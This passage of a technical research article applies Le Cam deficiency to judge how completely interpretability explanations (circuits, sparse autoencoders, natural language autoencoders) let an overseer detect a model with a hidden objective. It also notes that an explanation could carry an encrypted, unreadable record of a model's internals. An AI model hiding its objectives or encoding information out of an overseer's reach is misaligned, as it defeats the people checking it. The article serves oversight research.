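If the excess log loss is 0.02 nats, the error rate can therefore rise by at most √0.01 = 0.1. This bound is nearly tight. Suppose the explanation is blank, the priors are equal, and the internals move the probability of a hidden objective to either 0.4 or 0.6. Using the explanation instead of the internals then adds 0.0201 nats of log loss and raises the error rate from 0.4 to 0.5.

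In *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability tools, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this bound for accuracy. The task is to predict a model's yes-or-no answer to a new input, given a record of its past answers and any explanation it has given in words. The bound limits how much an interpretability tool can improve the accuracy of that prediction. If the tool provides no further information about the answer, even an ideal predictor gains nothing from it.

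No such bound holds in the other direction. If both errors cost 1 in the running case, the explanation has no excess error at all, yet its excess log loss is still 0.091 nats. Classification error depends only on whether the posterior lies above or below one threshold, and the explanation can distort beliefs freely as long as they stay on the same side. Log loss depends on every threshold. For two states, we can write the excess as

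I(S; H | Z) = ∫₀¹ g(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt,

with g(t) again the gap under the V-shaped loss. A zero gap at t = 0.5 places no limit on the rest of the integral. *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* describes a similar representation, which builds a large family of divergences from the lowest error rate at each prior.

Like the weighted deficiency, the excess log loss can be small merely because the bad state is rare. If one model in 1,000 has a hidden objective, the excess log loss of a blank page is at most 0.0079 nats, so the blank page would meet a limit of 0.02.

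### When the loss has no upper limit

Deficiency bounds the excess loss as a fraction of the range of the loss, so there is no bound if that range is infinite. Suppose the internals reveal the state and the explanation is a flag that is wrong 1% of the time in either state. Its deficiency is 0.01. If either error brings a loss of M and the priors are equal, using the explanation instead of the internals raises the expected loss by 0.01M. This increase grows without limit as M increases, and the same problem arises for any deficiency above zero.

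Log loss is unbounded too, because assigning probability 0 to the truth gives an infinite loss. A reader who imitates H, as in the proof of the randomisation theorem, copies the flag and reports certainty, so their loss is infinite 1% of the time. A sensible reader would report 99% and have an expected loss of 0.056 nats. That is 5.6 times the deficiency, and if the flag were wrong one time in a million, the ratio would be about 15. So no fixed multiple of the deficiency bounds the excess log loss, although with two states the excess is at most log 2, about 0.69 nats.

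If an overseer cannot put an upper limit on the loss from a catastrophe, the earlier bound on the share of hidden objectives missed still holds in each state, but the overseer can no longer use it to bound the expected loss.

### All losses or a stated class?

The main reason to demand completeness for all losses is that nobody knows which decisions will later depend on an explanation. A developer may write it for a release decision, and an investigator may use it a year later to decide whether to retrain the model. The harm done by each kind of error also changes after deployment, as do opinions about how common hidden objectives are. The one-line explanation of the three-prompt record is complete for weights from 0.1 to 0.9, but an overseer's weight could easily fall outside that range. If one model in 1,000 has a hidden objective and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the weight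 is 0.005.

The argument against considering every possible loss is that some losses penalize the omission of detail nobody needs, such as the twentieth decimal place of an activation. Torgersen credits the statistician Erich Lehmann with the point that decision problems of no practical interest can spoil an overall comparison. Van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledge this difficulty for features that must serve every task. They suggest that image features might be judged by whether people can see a difference between the original and the reconstruction. But this requires an assumption about what matters, which their theory was meant to avoid.

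Torgersen defines a deficiency that takes the worst case only over a chosen class of losses. In 2014 van Rooyen and Williamson still described the theory of such restricted comparisons for features as open and uncharted. Whoever chooses the class can leave out the decisions in which the explanation does badly. An overseer should therefore fix the class before seeing any results, and should include the most extreme losses that seem credible.

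How much it helps to consider only a class of decisions depends on the number of states. If the only question is whether a model has a hidden objective, all losses reduce to one curve over the weight w. An overseer can inspect the whole curve with little extra effort, so there seems to be no good reason to consider only some losses. If the state has many values, such as every possible objective or every possible input, requiring the explanation to work for all losses brings in far more irrelevant decisions. A stated class is then the more reasonable standard, and monotone decisions are a good candidate when the states differ in severity.

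## How can deficiency be estimated from data?

The linear program for deficiency requires the exact probability of every signal value in every state, but researchers have only samples. They can count how often each value occurs, or train a network to imitate H from Z and measure how well it does. The methods they have tried so far either need very many samples or compute something other than the deficiency.

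### Counting signal values

Suppose researchers have samples of both signals from each state. They can replace each probability with the observed frequency and solve the linear program. If Ẑ(s) and Ĥ(s) are the observed distributions, the result differs from the true deficiency by at most

max over s of TV(Ẑ(s), Z(s)) + max over s of TV(Ĥ(s), H(s)).

This follows from the triangle inequality, because no kernel can move Ẑ(s) and Z(s) further apart.

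If a signal has k possible values and researchers draw n samples in a state, the expected total variation between the observed and true distributions is at most ½√(k/n). With 1,000 values, 100,000 samples per state are enough to keep this expected error to 0.05. If Z and H each have 1,000 values, 400,000 samples of each signal per state are enough to keep the sum of their expected errors to 0.05.

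What counts as a sample depends on the state, meaning what the overseer wants to learn. If they want to know which of two particular models they face, each prompt gives a new sample, and 400,000 prompts is feasible. If they want to know whether a model has any hidden objective, each sample should come from a different model, because many prompts to one model show only how that model behaves. That would require hundreds of thousands of models with known hidden objectives, which nobody has.

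Too few samples of H make the estimate too high. Suppose the explanation is a blank page and H has 1,000 values, all equally likely in both states. H then carries no information about the state, so the deficiency is 0. But with 1,000 samples per state, the two observed distributions differ by chance, with a total variation of about 0.52, and the estimated deficiency is about 0.26. With 100,000 samples per state, the estimated deficiency is still about 0.03.

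Having too few samples of Z lowers the estimate. If the explanations are texts and no text occurs twice, each text appears to identify the state it came from. A kernel fitted to these samples can then reproduce H exactly, so the estimate is 0 however poor the explanations are.

### Clustering the signals

Grouping similar values into clusters makes the tables smaller. Let c(H) be the cluster that a reading of the internals falls into. Clustering H can only lower the deficiency:

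δ(Z→c(H)) ≤ δ(Z→H).

To see why, take the best imitation of H and report only its cluster. This last step cannot increase the total variation. Clustering Z can only raise the deficiency:

δ(c(Z)→H) ≥ δ(Z→H).

A reader who has Z can always work out c(Z), so they can make any imitation that a reader of c(Z) can make.

The explanation Z, which flags 70% of models with a hidden objective and 30% of benign ones, has a deficiency of 0.2 relative to the internals H, whose corresponding rates are 90% and 10%. If we merge the two values of H, H no longer carries any information for Z to reproduce, and the deficiency falls to 0. If we merge only the two values of Z, the explanation carries no information and the deficiency rises to 0.4. Merging both gives 0. For real signals, researchers will usually have to cluster both Z and H, and the result can then be higher or lower than the true deficiency.

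The triangle inequality limits how much clustering H can hide:

δ(Z→H) ≤ δ(Z→c(H)) + δ(c(H)→H).

*Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) bounds the last term for data sorted into cells. A kernel can turn each cell back into full readings by drawing from a reference distribution that is the same in every state. The error is small if the true distribution within each cell hardly changes with the state. For n independent observations, the bound is n times as large.

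Guo and colleagues give an algorithm for choosing the clusters. They point out that if each signal value, such as a text or an X-ray, occurs only once, an ideal reasoner will seem perfect. Their algorithm sorts explanations into, for example, 10 to 200 clusters. It then sorts the model's inputs into 50 to 500 clusters, separately within each combination of explanation cluster and model prediction. This nesting ensures that the clustered explanation is still a garbling of the clustered input.

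The algorithm estimates the posteriors on half of the data and checks them on the other half. It rejects any clustering whose score is at least 0.01 higher on the first half than on the second, then picks the remaining clustering with the highest score on all the data. In an example where a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, the clustered patient data, which included chest X-rays, raised the ideal reasoner's expected payoff by about 0.12, or roughly 25%.

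This procedure estimates the value of a signal in one decision, not a deficiency, and it has no sample-size guarantee. The clusters could be inputs to the linear program, but the result would have the biases described above. The nesting seems worth keeping, because without it a clustered explanation could appear to contain information that the clustered internals lack.

### Information sufficiency

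Darrin and colleagues note that deficiency is hard to estimate from samples and compute a different quantity, information sufficiency. Applied to an explanation and an activation, it is

I_S(Z→H) = average of −log f(H) − average of −log M(H | Z).

Here f is a probability density fitted to H alone, and M is a learned simulator that takes Z and outputs a density for H. Both are Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of normal distributions. The score is how much knowing Z reduces the log loss of predicting H, so a high score is supposed to indicate a low deficiency.

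Darrin and colleagues tested the score on 34 text embedders. For each pair, they trained a simulator to predict one embedding from the other, then ranked the embedders by their median score for simulating the others. This ranking, which requires no labelled data, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the embedders' average performance on 56 language tasks from a public benchmark, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For individual task types, the correlation ranged from 0.78 for reranking texts by relevance to 0.89 for retrieving documents.

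They repeated the test with models that embed molecules, computing the scores from 250,000 commercially available compounds. The rank correlation was 0.94 over 31 tasks, such as predicting toxicity or how the body absorbs a drug. It was below 0.8 on tasks about excretion, where even the fitted predictors did poorly. The trained models that scored below an untrained network all did worse than it on the tasks too.

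These correlations are high enough to make the score useful for deciding which embedder to try first. They don't make it a bound on the deficiency, and Darrin and colleagues themselves call it a proxy. Imperfect fitting makes both averages in the formula too large, and one is subtracted from the other, so

I_S(Z→H) = I(Z; H) + (excess loss of f) − (excess loss of M),

where I(Z; H) is the mutual information. A poor f raises the score and a poor M lowers it. Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, describe information sufficiency as a lower bound on mutual information, but that holds only if the excess loss of f is no larger than that of M.

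Even the exact mutual information would be a poor guide to the deficiency, because it is symmetric. In the earlier example, the activation holds two bits, u and v, and the explanation contains only u. Their mutual information is 1 bit. If the state is the input, the deficiency of the explanation relative to the activation is ½, while the deficiency of the activation relative to the explanation is 0. If f and M fitted perfectly, information sufficiency would be the same in both directions, so any asymmetry in the score comes from imperfect fitting.

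Fosse and colleagues rely on that asymmetry. They fine-tune a language model on each of several tasks and conclude that task U includes task V if the embeddings from U simulate those from V better than the reverse. They tested this on artificial sequences, where one task checked the first character, another the last, and a third both, and on five language tasks, from parsing sentences to summarising text. They report that the method recovered the expected relations between tasks. The asymmetry may therefore reflect a real difference in how easy the embeddings are to simulate, but it is not the asymmetry of deficiency.

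The score also gives credit for everything in H, whether or not it matters to the overseer. The fraction of variance explained has the same weakness.

### A deficiency based on log loss

Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, train networks to compress an input while keeping what is needed to predict an output. Their training objective includes a quantity that they also call deficiency. If H is the input, Z the compressed version and S the output, it is

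min over e of Σₕ P(h) KL( P(S | h) ‖ Σ_z e(z | h) P(S | z) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and e is a rule for choosing z after seeing h. Banerjee and Montúfar prove that this equals a gap in log loss. The gap is the extra loss of a person who sees H but may report only the beliefs that some z would produce, or mixtures of those beliefs.

Le Cam's deficiency measures what a reader can do after receiving Z. In this version, someone who has seen H chooses a new z, so the randomisation happens at the input of the explanation instead of its output. This tests whether the possible explanations cover a wide enough range of beliefs, not whether the overseer receives the right one, and the result can be zero even when Z is not sufficient for H.

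Banerjee and Montúfar show this with a signal that is sometimes blank. In the running case, suppose that half of the models have a hidden objective. The internals reveal whether a model has one for five sixths of models and contain no information about it for the rest. The explanation preserves this information for four fifths of the models whose internals reveal it, and is blank for all others.

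| Out of 60 models | Internals, H | Explanation, Z |
|---|---|---|
| State revealed | 50 | 40 |
| Blank | 10 | 20 |
| Expected errors if the overseer guesses after a blank | 5 | 10 |

An answer from either signal makes the overseer certain of the state, and a blank leaves the probability of a hidden objective at one half. Z and H can therefore produce exactly the same beliefs. The rule e can copy h, so Banerjee and Montúfar's deficiency is 0.

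The overseer's error rate is 1/12 with the internals and 1/6 with the explanation, so Le Cam's deficiency δ(Z→H) is at least 1/12. A reader can reach this value by replacing half of the blanks with random guesses. The imitation then has the right share of blanks and is wrong only in the answer it gives for one model in 12, so the deficiency is exactly 1/12.

**Unique information.** Banerjee and Montúfar contrast their measure with the unique information that H has about S relative to Z, defined as

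UI = min over Q of I_Q(S; H | Z).

Here Q ranges over all joint distributions of S, H and Z that match the true joint distributions of (S, H) and (S, Z). Taking the minimum removes any effect of how H and Z vary together, which Blackwell's comparison also ignores. In the example with blanks, UI is 1/6 bit. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) relates this quantity to decision problems and to Le Cam's deficiencies. UI is zero exactly when Z is sufficient for H, provided the prior gives every state some probability.

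If Z comes from H alone, the unique information (UI) equals I(S; H | Z), the excess log loss. They can differ if Z draws on other evidence. Suppose S has two equally likely states, and Z and H are signals of S that are each 90% accurate and independent given the state. Someone who has Z would still learn about 0.21 bits from H, but UI is 0 because either signal can replace the other.

Unique information also gives an upper bound on the weighted deficiency. If Q is the joint distribution that reaches the minimum, a reader can imitate H by drawing h with the probabilities Q(h | z). Pinsker's inequality then gives

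δ_π(Z→H) ≤ √(UI / 2),

with UI in nats. In the example, the bound is 0.24 and the weighted deficiency is 0.083. But computing UI requires the same probability tables as the linear program, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

In Banerjee and Montúfar's experiments, the network draws M compressed versions of each input during training, averages the resulting predictions and then computes the log loss of the average. The training objective also penalizes the information that the compressed version keeps about the input. With M = 1, this is the variational information bottleneck, an older method.

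On images of handwritten digits, M = 12 was about as accurate as M = 1 while keeping about 50 fewer bits of information about the input at one setting of the penalty. On corrupted digits, Banerjee and Montúfar's variants made 6% to 15% fewer errors than the older method. On corrupted photographs, they made between 3% fewer errors and 1% more.

These results suggest that the objective is good for training, at least on digits. The experiments include no case with a known deficiency, so they don't test whether the objective measures deficiency accurately. An overseer who gets only one explanation can't average over 12, so M = 1 is the more relevant setting for them.

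### Learned simulators

*Le Cam Distortion* stays closer to the definition of deficiency. It trains a simulator to turn one kind of data into another and measures the remaining mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To compute the MMD, each function in a chosen family of smooth functions is averaged over each of the two samples, and the MMD is the largest difference between those averages. The MMD is called a kernel method, where "kernel" means a measure of similarity between two data points rather than a rule for turning one signal into another.

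With the usual scaling, the MMD is at most twice the total variation, but a small MMD does not imply a small total variation. *Le Cam Distortion* tests this with two distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes. Their total variation was about 0.40, while their MMD, computed with a wide similarity function, was about 0.

Training can also fail to find the best simulator. In a test with 20-dimensional data, the best simulator would have added noise with a standard deviation of about 4.9 to one dimension, but the trained one added 1.67. In another check, the estimated deficiency rose steadily as the data were rounded more coarsely, as expected.

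*Le Cam Distortion* acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if the chosen family of simulators includes the best kernel and the estimate of the distance converges. It also warns that estimates such as the MMD are unreliable in high dimensions, and that a safety certificate based on an estimate that has not converged is "vacuous". The paper derives a lower bound of about 8.49 for a deficiency, which cannot exceed 1, so its theoretical figures also need checking.

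Another problem for an overseer is that the method fits its simulator to unlabelled data. It therefore compares distributions pooled over all states, while deficiency requires a match in each state separately. Suppose half of all models have a hidden objective. The 0.9/0.1 internals then flag half of all models. A simulator given only a blank page can match that rate by tossing a coin, so the blank page would get a perfect score on the pooled comparison even though its deficiency is 0.4.

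### Statistical and computational deficiency

The definition of deficiency takes a minimum over every possible kernel, including ones that no computer could run, but a trained simulator has limited computing power. *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (Akdemir, 2025) distinguishes statistical deficiency, which is Le Cam's original quantity, from computational deficiency, which allows only kernels that an algorithm can run in polynomial time. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Computational deficiency is never lower than statistical deficiency, because it takes the minimum over a smaller set of kernels.

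The gap between them can be very large. Akdemir gives the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the key from the message, but an attacker with realistic resources would learn almost nothing. Similarly, an explanation could contain a complete but encrypted reading of the model's internals. Its statistical deficiency would be 0, but it would be useless to an overseer without the key.

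Computational deficiency is arguably more useful to an overseer, who also has limited time and computing power. But training a simulator does not measure it either, because the trained network is only one efficient kernel, and a better architecture or longer training might produce another with a much smaller error.

### Why a simulator and a discriminator do not give a bound

One could try to improve on the MMD by training a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish real readings of H from imitated ones in each state. The discriminator's advantage is the share of real readings it labels as real minus the share of imitated readings it labels as real. The total variation is the advantage of the best possible discriminator.

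The deficiency is the best discriminator's advantage against the best simulator. A trained simulator may leave more error than necessary, which raises the estimate, while a trained discriminator may fail to detect some of that error, which lowers it. The measured advantage depends on both trained networks, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the deficiency. The MMD can also miss error because it compares distributions using only smooth functions.

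For example, suppose the internals contain two bits that are equal if the model has a hidden objective and different if it is benign. Each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both states. A blank explanation has a deficiency of ½. But if a simulator generates the bits by tossing two fair coins, the measured advantage of a discriminator that looks at each bit separately would be 0.

Now suppose the explanation gives those two bits and H is a flag that appears exactly when the model has a hidden objective. The explanation is sufficient, so the deficiency is 0. But a simulator that reads only one of the bits can do no better than chance, and a perfect discriminator would measure an advantage of at least ½.

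Comparisons between probes fail in a similar way. A researcher might train one probe to predict the state from H and another to predict it from Z, then treat the difference between their error rates as the information the explanation lost. Each probe's expected error rate on new data is at least the Bayes risk of its signal, but the excess may differ between the probes.

| Lowest possible error with H | Probe on H | Lowest possible error with Z | Probe on Z | True gap | Measured gap |
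|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The bottom row could easily occur if the explanation makes plain what the activation encodes in a complicated way. When Z comes from H alone, the true gap cannot be negative, so a clearly negative measurement shows that the probe on H is too weak. Researchers can avoid this case by letting the probe on H compute Z and apply the probe on Z when that works better. The measured gap can still be too large or too small. Even the true gap covers only one decision, so it is at best a lower bound on the deficiency.

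### How to get valid bounds

**An upper bound** requires a fixed kernel and an estimate of its error that is not too low. Any kernel will do, including a trained simulator, as long as researchers test it on data they did not use for training. Total variation can be difficult to measure, but if H has few possible values, researchers can simply count how often each value occurs among real and imitated readings in each state. On average, chance differences make the observed total variation larger than the true one, so the estimate tends to be too high rather than too low.

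Suppose there are two states, and researchers collect 1,000 independent real readings and 1,000 imitated ones in each. Adding 0.06 to the larger of the two observed distances gives a 95% confidence upper bound on the deficiency. The explanation can be of any length and variety, because the count involves only H.

An upper bound is also possible for continuous activations with added noise, if the state is the input. A reader can rebuild the activation from the explanation and add noise with the same standard deviation β. The total variation for each input is then exactly 2Φ(d / 2β) − 1, the earlier formula, where d is the distance between the rebuilt and original activations. With 95% confidence, the weighted deficiency is at most the average of these values over 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, plus 0.012. The same calculation works for the substitution test, because a language model's output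 probabilities are known exactly.

This kind of bound also applies when the state is which of several models the overseer faces. If one reconstructor works for all of them, the average total variation over each model's prompts limits how far the imitation can be from that model's activations overall. But the bound is often close to 1. If an explanation captures 80% of the variance of 4,000 independent numbers, d is still about 28 times the standard deviation of one number. Unless the noise is of similar size, the total variation for each input is nearly 1.

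The learned simulator M from information sufficiency gives another upper bound on deficiency if researchers know the noise and add it after Z has been fixed. The average of −log M(H | Z), minus the entropy of the noise, is at least the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and imitated activations. By Pinsker's inequality, the square root of half this difference is an upper bound on the weighted deficiency. This bound is uninformative if the difference is 2 nats or more, a small amount for an activation with thousands of numbers.

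**A lower bound** requires a decision in which Z does worse than H. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Shuffled Histograms from a Retained Statistic* (2026) gives an exact formula for finite signals. In the notation used here, δ(Z→H) is the largest value of

Σₕ Σₛ αₛ(h) P(h | s) − Σ_z max over h of Σₛ αₛ(h) P(z | s).

Each αₛ(h) is the reward for naming the outcome h in state s, multiplied by that state's weight. It must lie between 0 and the state's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The expression before the minus sign is the expected reward of a person who sees H and names it, and the expression after it is the highest expected reward anyone can get with Z.

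For the 0.7/0.3 explanation, each state has a weight of ½, which is included in the reward. The reward is ½ for answering "flag" when the model has a hidden objective or "no flag" when it is benign, and 0 otherwise. Summed over the two states, the expected reward is 0.9 for a person with the internals and 0.7 for a person with the explanation, so the deficiency is at least 0.2.

If the probabilities are known, any permitted choice of rewards gives a valid lower bound. With samples, researchers should choose the rewards first and then estimate both expressions from new data. Chance patterns make Z look more useful than it is, so the estimated bound is too low on average, which is again the safe direction. With 1,000 independent samples of each signal in each of two equally weighted states, subtracting 0.04 from the estimate gives a 95% confidence lower bound. If the observed frequencies for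 the 0.7/0.3 explanation matched the true ones, these calculations would place its deficiency between 0.16 and 0.26.

The lower bound is useless for free-text explanations. If no text occurs twice, Z appears to reveal the state, and the estimated bound is never above 0. Clustering the texts doesn't help, because it can only raise the deficiency, so a lower bound for the clustered texts need not hold for the originals. Training a probe on the texts doesn't help either, because its errors might come from the probe itself rather than from information missing from the texts.

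It is therefore easier to certify that a text is nearly complete for a simple signal, such as a flag, than to prove that it is incomplete. But the certificate covers only that signal, and the text's deficiency relative to the model's full internals could be much higher.

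## What do existing completeness scores measure?

Interpretability researchers already publish scores for how faithful or complete their explanations are. Each score implies a state, a signal to imitate and a loss, even if nobody names them. For four common scores, the implied choices are roughly these:

| Score | What the explanation must reproduce | State | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | The model's answers on one task | The input | Gap between average answers |
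| Circuit completeness | The same answers after researchers remove parts | The input and the removed parts | The same gap, for the worst removal |
| Fraction of variance explained (FVE) | The activation | The activation itself | Squared error |
| Rise in loss after substitution | The model's next-token predictions | The input | Log loss on the actual next token |

None of these states includes whether the model has a hidden objective, so an overseer who wants to use the score to find that out needs a separate argument that the score is relevant.

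### Faithfulness and completeness of circuits

The definitions for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, continues a sentence about Mary and John going to a store. The sentence stops after "John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The paper's circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words.

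To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. They measured the logit difference between the two names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. If F is the average logit difference over many sentences, M the model and C the circuit, faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The full model's average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the other. The circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance.

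Because F is an average, errors on different sentences can cancel. A circuit with a logit difference of 7.12 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest would have a perfect score, even though it would give both names equal probability on the rest.

Faithfulness also fails to detect missing pathways, because a circuit that includes only one of two redundant pathways can still reproduce every output. But if researchers remove the included pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if

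|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C,

where C∖K means the circuit without the parts in K.

They had already seen this problem in GPT-2 itself. When they disabled all the heads that normally copy the answer to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied it instead. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

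The completeness test treats the removals as part of the state and searches for the worst one, much as ordinary deficiency takes the worst state. This is an improvement for an overseer who plans to disable part of a model. But the test still averages over sentences of one kind, so it cannot detect a pathway that is active only on other inputs.

Testing every subset is also impossible, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps for their main circuit, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the gap larger found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Such a search can prove that a circuit is incomplete, but not that it is complete, because it may miss a subset with a larger gap.

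More recent methods build circuits from individual connections, which makes the search far harder. One circuit in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) has about 826 connections and therefore more than 10²⁴⁸ subsets.

A check that takes much less computation is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the rest of the model can still do the task. This is the completeness test with K equal to C. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes it as a test of necessity, and running the circuit alone as a test of sufficiency. If the rest of the model still works, the circuit has missed a pathway, but the circuit may be missing something even if the rest fails. In *Query Circuits*, the remainder performed close to chance even for circuits that did poorly on their own, because neither the circuit nor the remainder was enough without the other.

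### How much circuits vary

Wu and colleagues use a version of faithfulness that compares two inputs. For example, x₁ might be "The book on the table" and x₀ "The books on the table". Let M(x) be the probability the model gives to singular verbs minus the probability it gives to plural ones, and let M_C(x) be the same quantity when only the circuit responds to the input and all other connections keep their values from x₀. Faithfulness is then

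Φ = [M_C(x₁) − M_C(x₀)] / [M(x₁) − M(x₀)],

and a perfect score is 1. In effect, the state is which of the two sentences the model is reading, and the score is the share of the model's reaction that the circuit reproduces.

Three kinds of variation affect such results. First, the circuit changes when researchers draw a new sample of sentences from the same source. Wu and colleagues measured this variation by the overlap between circuits found on four samples of 1,000 sentences, and reduced the variation with a better way of scoring connections.

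The second kind seems more serious for claims of completeness. Wu and colleagues found different circuits when they rephrased the task using different sentence templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with large overlaps between circuits within each group and almost none between the groups. Averaging over templates does not solve the problem, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways, and a circuit can at most be complete for the templates that someone has tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

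*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the Mary-and-John task on variants of the task. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit found on three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so the drop is not simply a failure to transfer. Scores from different variants may therefore not be comparable.

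Wu and colleagues consider the third kind of variation, between single sentences, largely harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − Φ|. For one sentence it was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections, but rose to around 80 when they added more connections. Such extreme values mostly occur when the change of input barely affects the model's score, which puts the denominator of Φ close to zero. If the change moves the model's score by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, unfaithfulness is 20, even though the two differ by only 0.02. A deficiency would not have this problem, because it is measured in total variation, which has no denominator.

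The method and the metric also affect which circuit researchers find. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, for the Mary-and-John task, different combinations of the two yielded different sets of heads, and none yielded the whole known circuit.

### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Faithfulness has no single definition outside circuit research either. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations of single predictions that either give each input feature an importance or select the most important features. They compare three criteria:

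- Infidelity is the squared error when someone uses the stated importances to predict how the model's score changes after a change to the input.
- Sufficiency is how much the score falls when the input keeps only the selected features.
- Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the input loses the selected features.

Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four input features and a score of 20 on the full input. They compare three explanations of that score, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

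| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation is best under each criterion. Features 1 and 2, for example, have the largest effects when changed one at a time, but keeping only those two preserves almost none of the score.

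Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the criteria is faulty. A list of features could mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it, and each criterion tests one of these readings. They suggest choosing the reading based on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to give the principal reasons for the refusal.

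In a comparison of experiments, the overseer's decision settles part of this question by fixing the state and the loss. The three criteria also differ from deficiency in that they score one explanation of one prediction, while deficiency is a property of the rule that produces explanations in every state. If a rule printed the same list of features for every model, the list might score well for some models, but the overseer would learn nothing from it about which model they faced.

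### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually score a sparse autoencoder by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is how much of the activation's variance its weighted sum of features accounts for. They also report how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when that sum replaces the activation.

FVE gives each direction in the space of activations a weight equal to its variance, and the variance can be very uneven. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. The cause is a small number of extremely large values, which earlier research found can be mostly independent of the input. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

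1 − FVE = w × (share unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained elsewhere).

The autoencoders reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so errors in other directions hardly affected the score. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their FVE was 99.96%, but they left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error in the other directions by about a third, which would raise the FVE only from 99.96% to about 99.98%. The rise in the model's loss after substitution was a more sensitive measure, falling by up to 44% in the models where one direction dominated.

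The most important features also differed between separately trained autoencoders. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another autoencoder trained on the same data. This does not prove that either autoencoder loses information, because different features can add up to the same activation. But a researcher who gives an overseer only the 50 most important features would give a very different list after each training run.

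Researchers often call the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that they use this name for several different quantities, so published estimates of how much remains unexplained are not interchangeable. Some of the remainder may not be well approximated by any short sum of features from one layer, and some may come from imperfect training.

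Researchers have tried to separate these causes by predicting the remainder from the original activation with a linear formula. A better set of features could have captured whatever the formula predicts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the model Gemma-2-9b. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller remainder, and a linear formula could predict less of it.

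These results are useful for training better autoencoders. They are less informative about the overseer's loss, because predicting the remainder requires the activation, which the overseer doesn't have. The overseer loses nothing if the remainder's distribution, given the listed features, is the same for benign models and models with a hidden objective. If it differs, even a small remainder could contain the only useful evidence.

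### How natural language autoencoders work

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the list of features with text. They work in four steps:

1. The researchers run the model on some text, record the activation h at one layer and one position, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes four or five short passages describing h.
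3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, reads the description. A learned formula turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

Before this joint training, both copies go through a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes a summary of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover activations from the summaries. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

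The warm start also makes the text readable. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. A penalty for moving too far from the initial writing style helps keep the text readable.

In decision terms, the unknown here is h itself, the action is a guess at h, and the loss is squared distance. A person with the internals has a loss of zero, while the best guess without any information is the average activation. With the best possible reconstructor, therefore,

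FVE = 1 − R(Z) / R(blank page).

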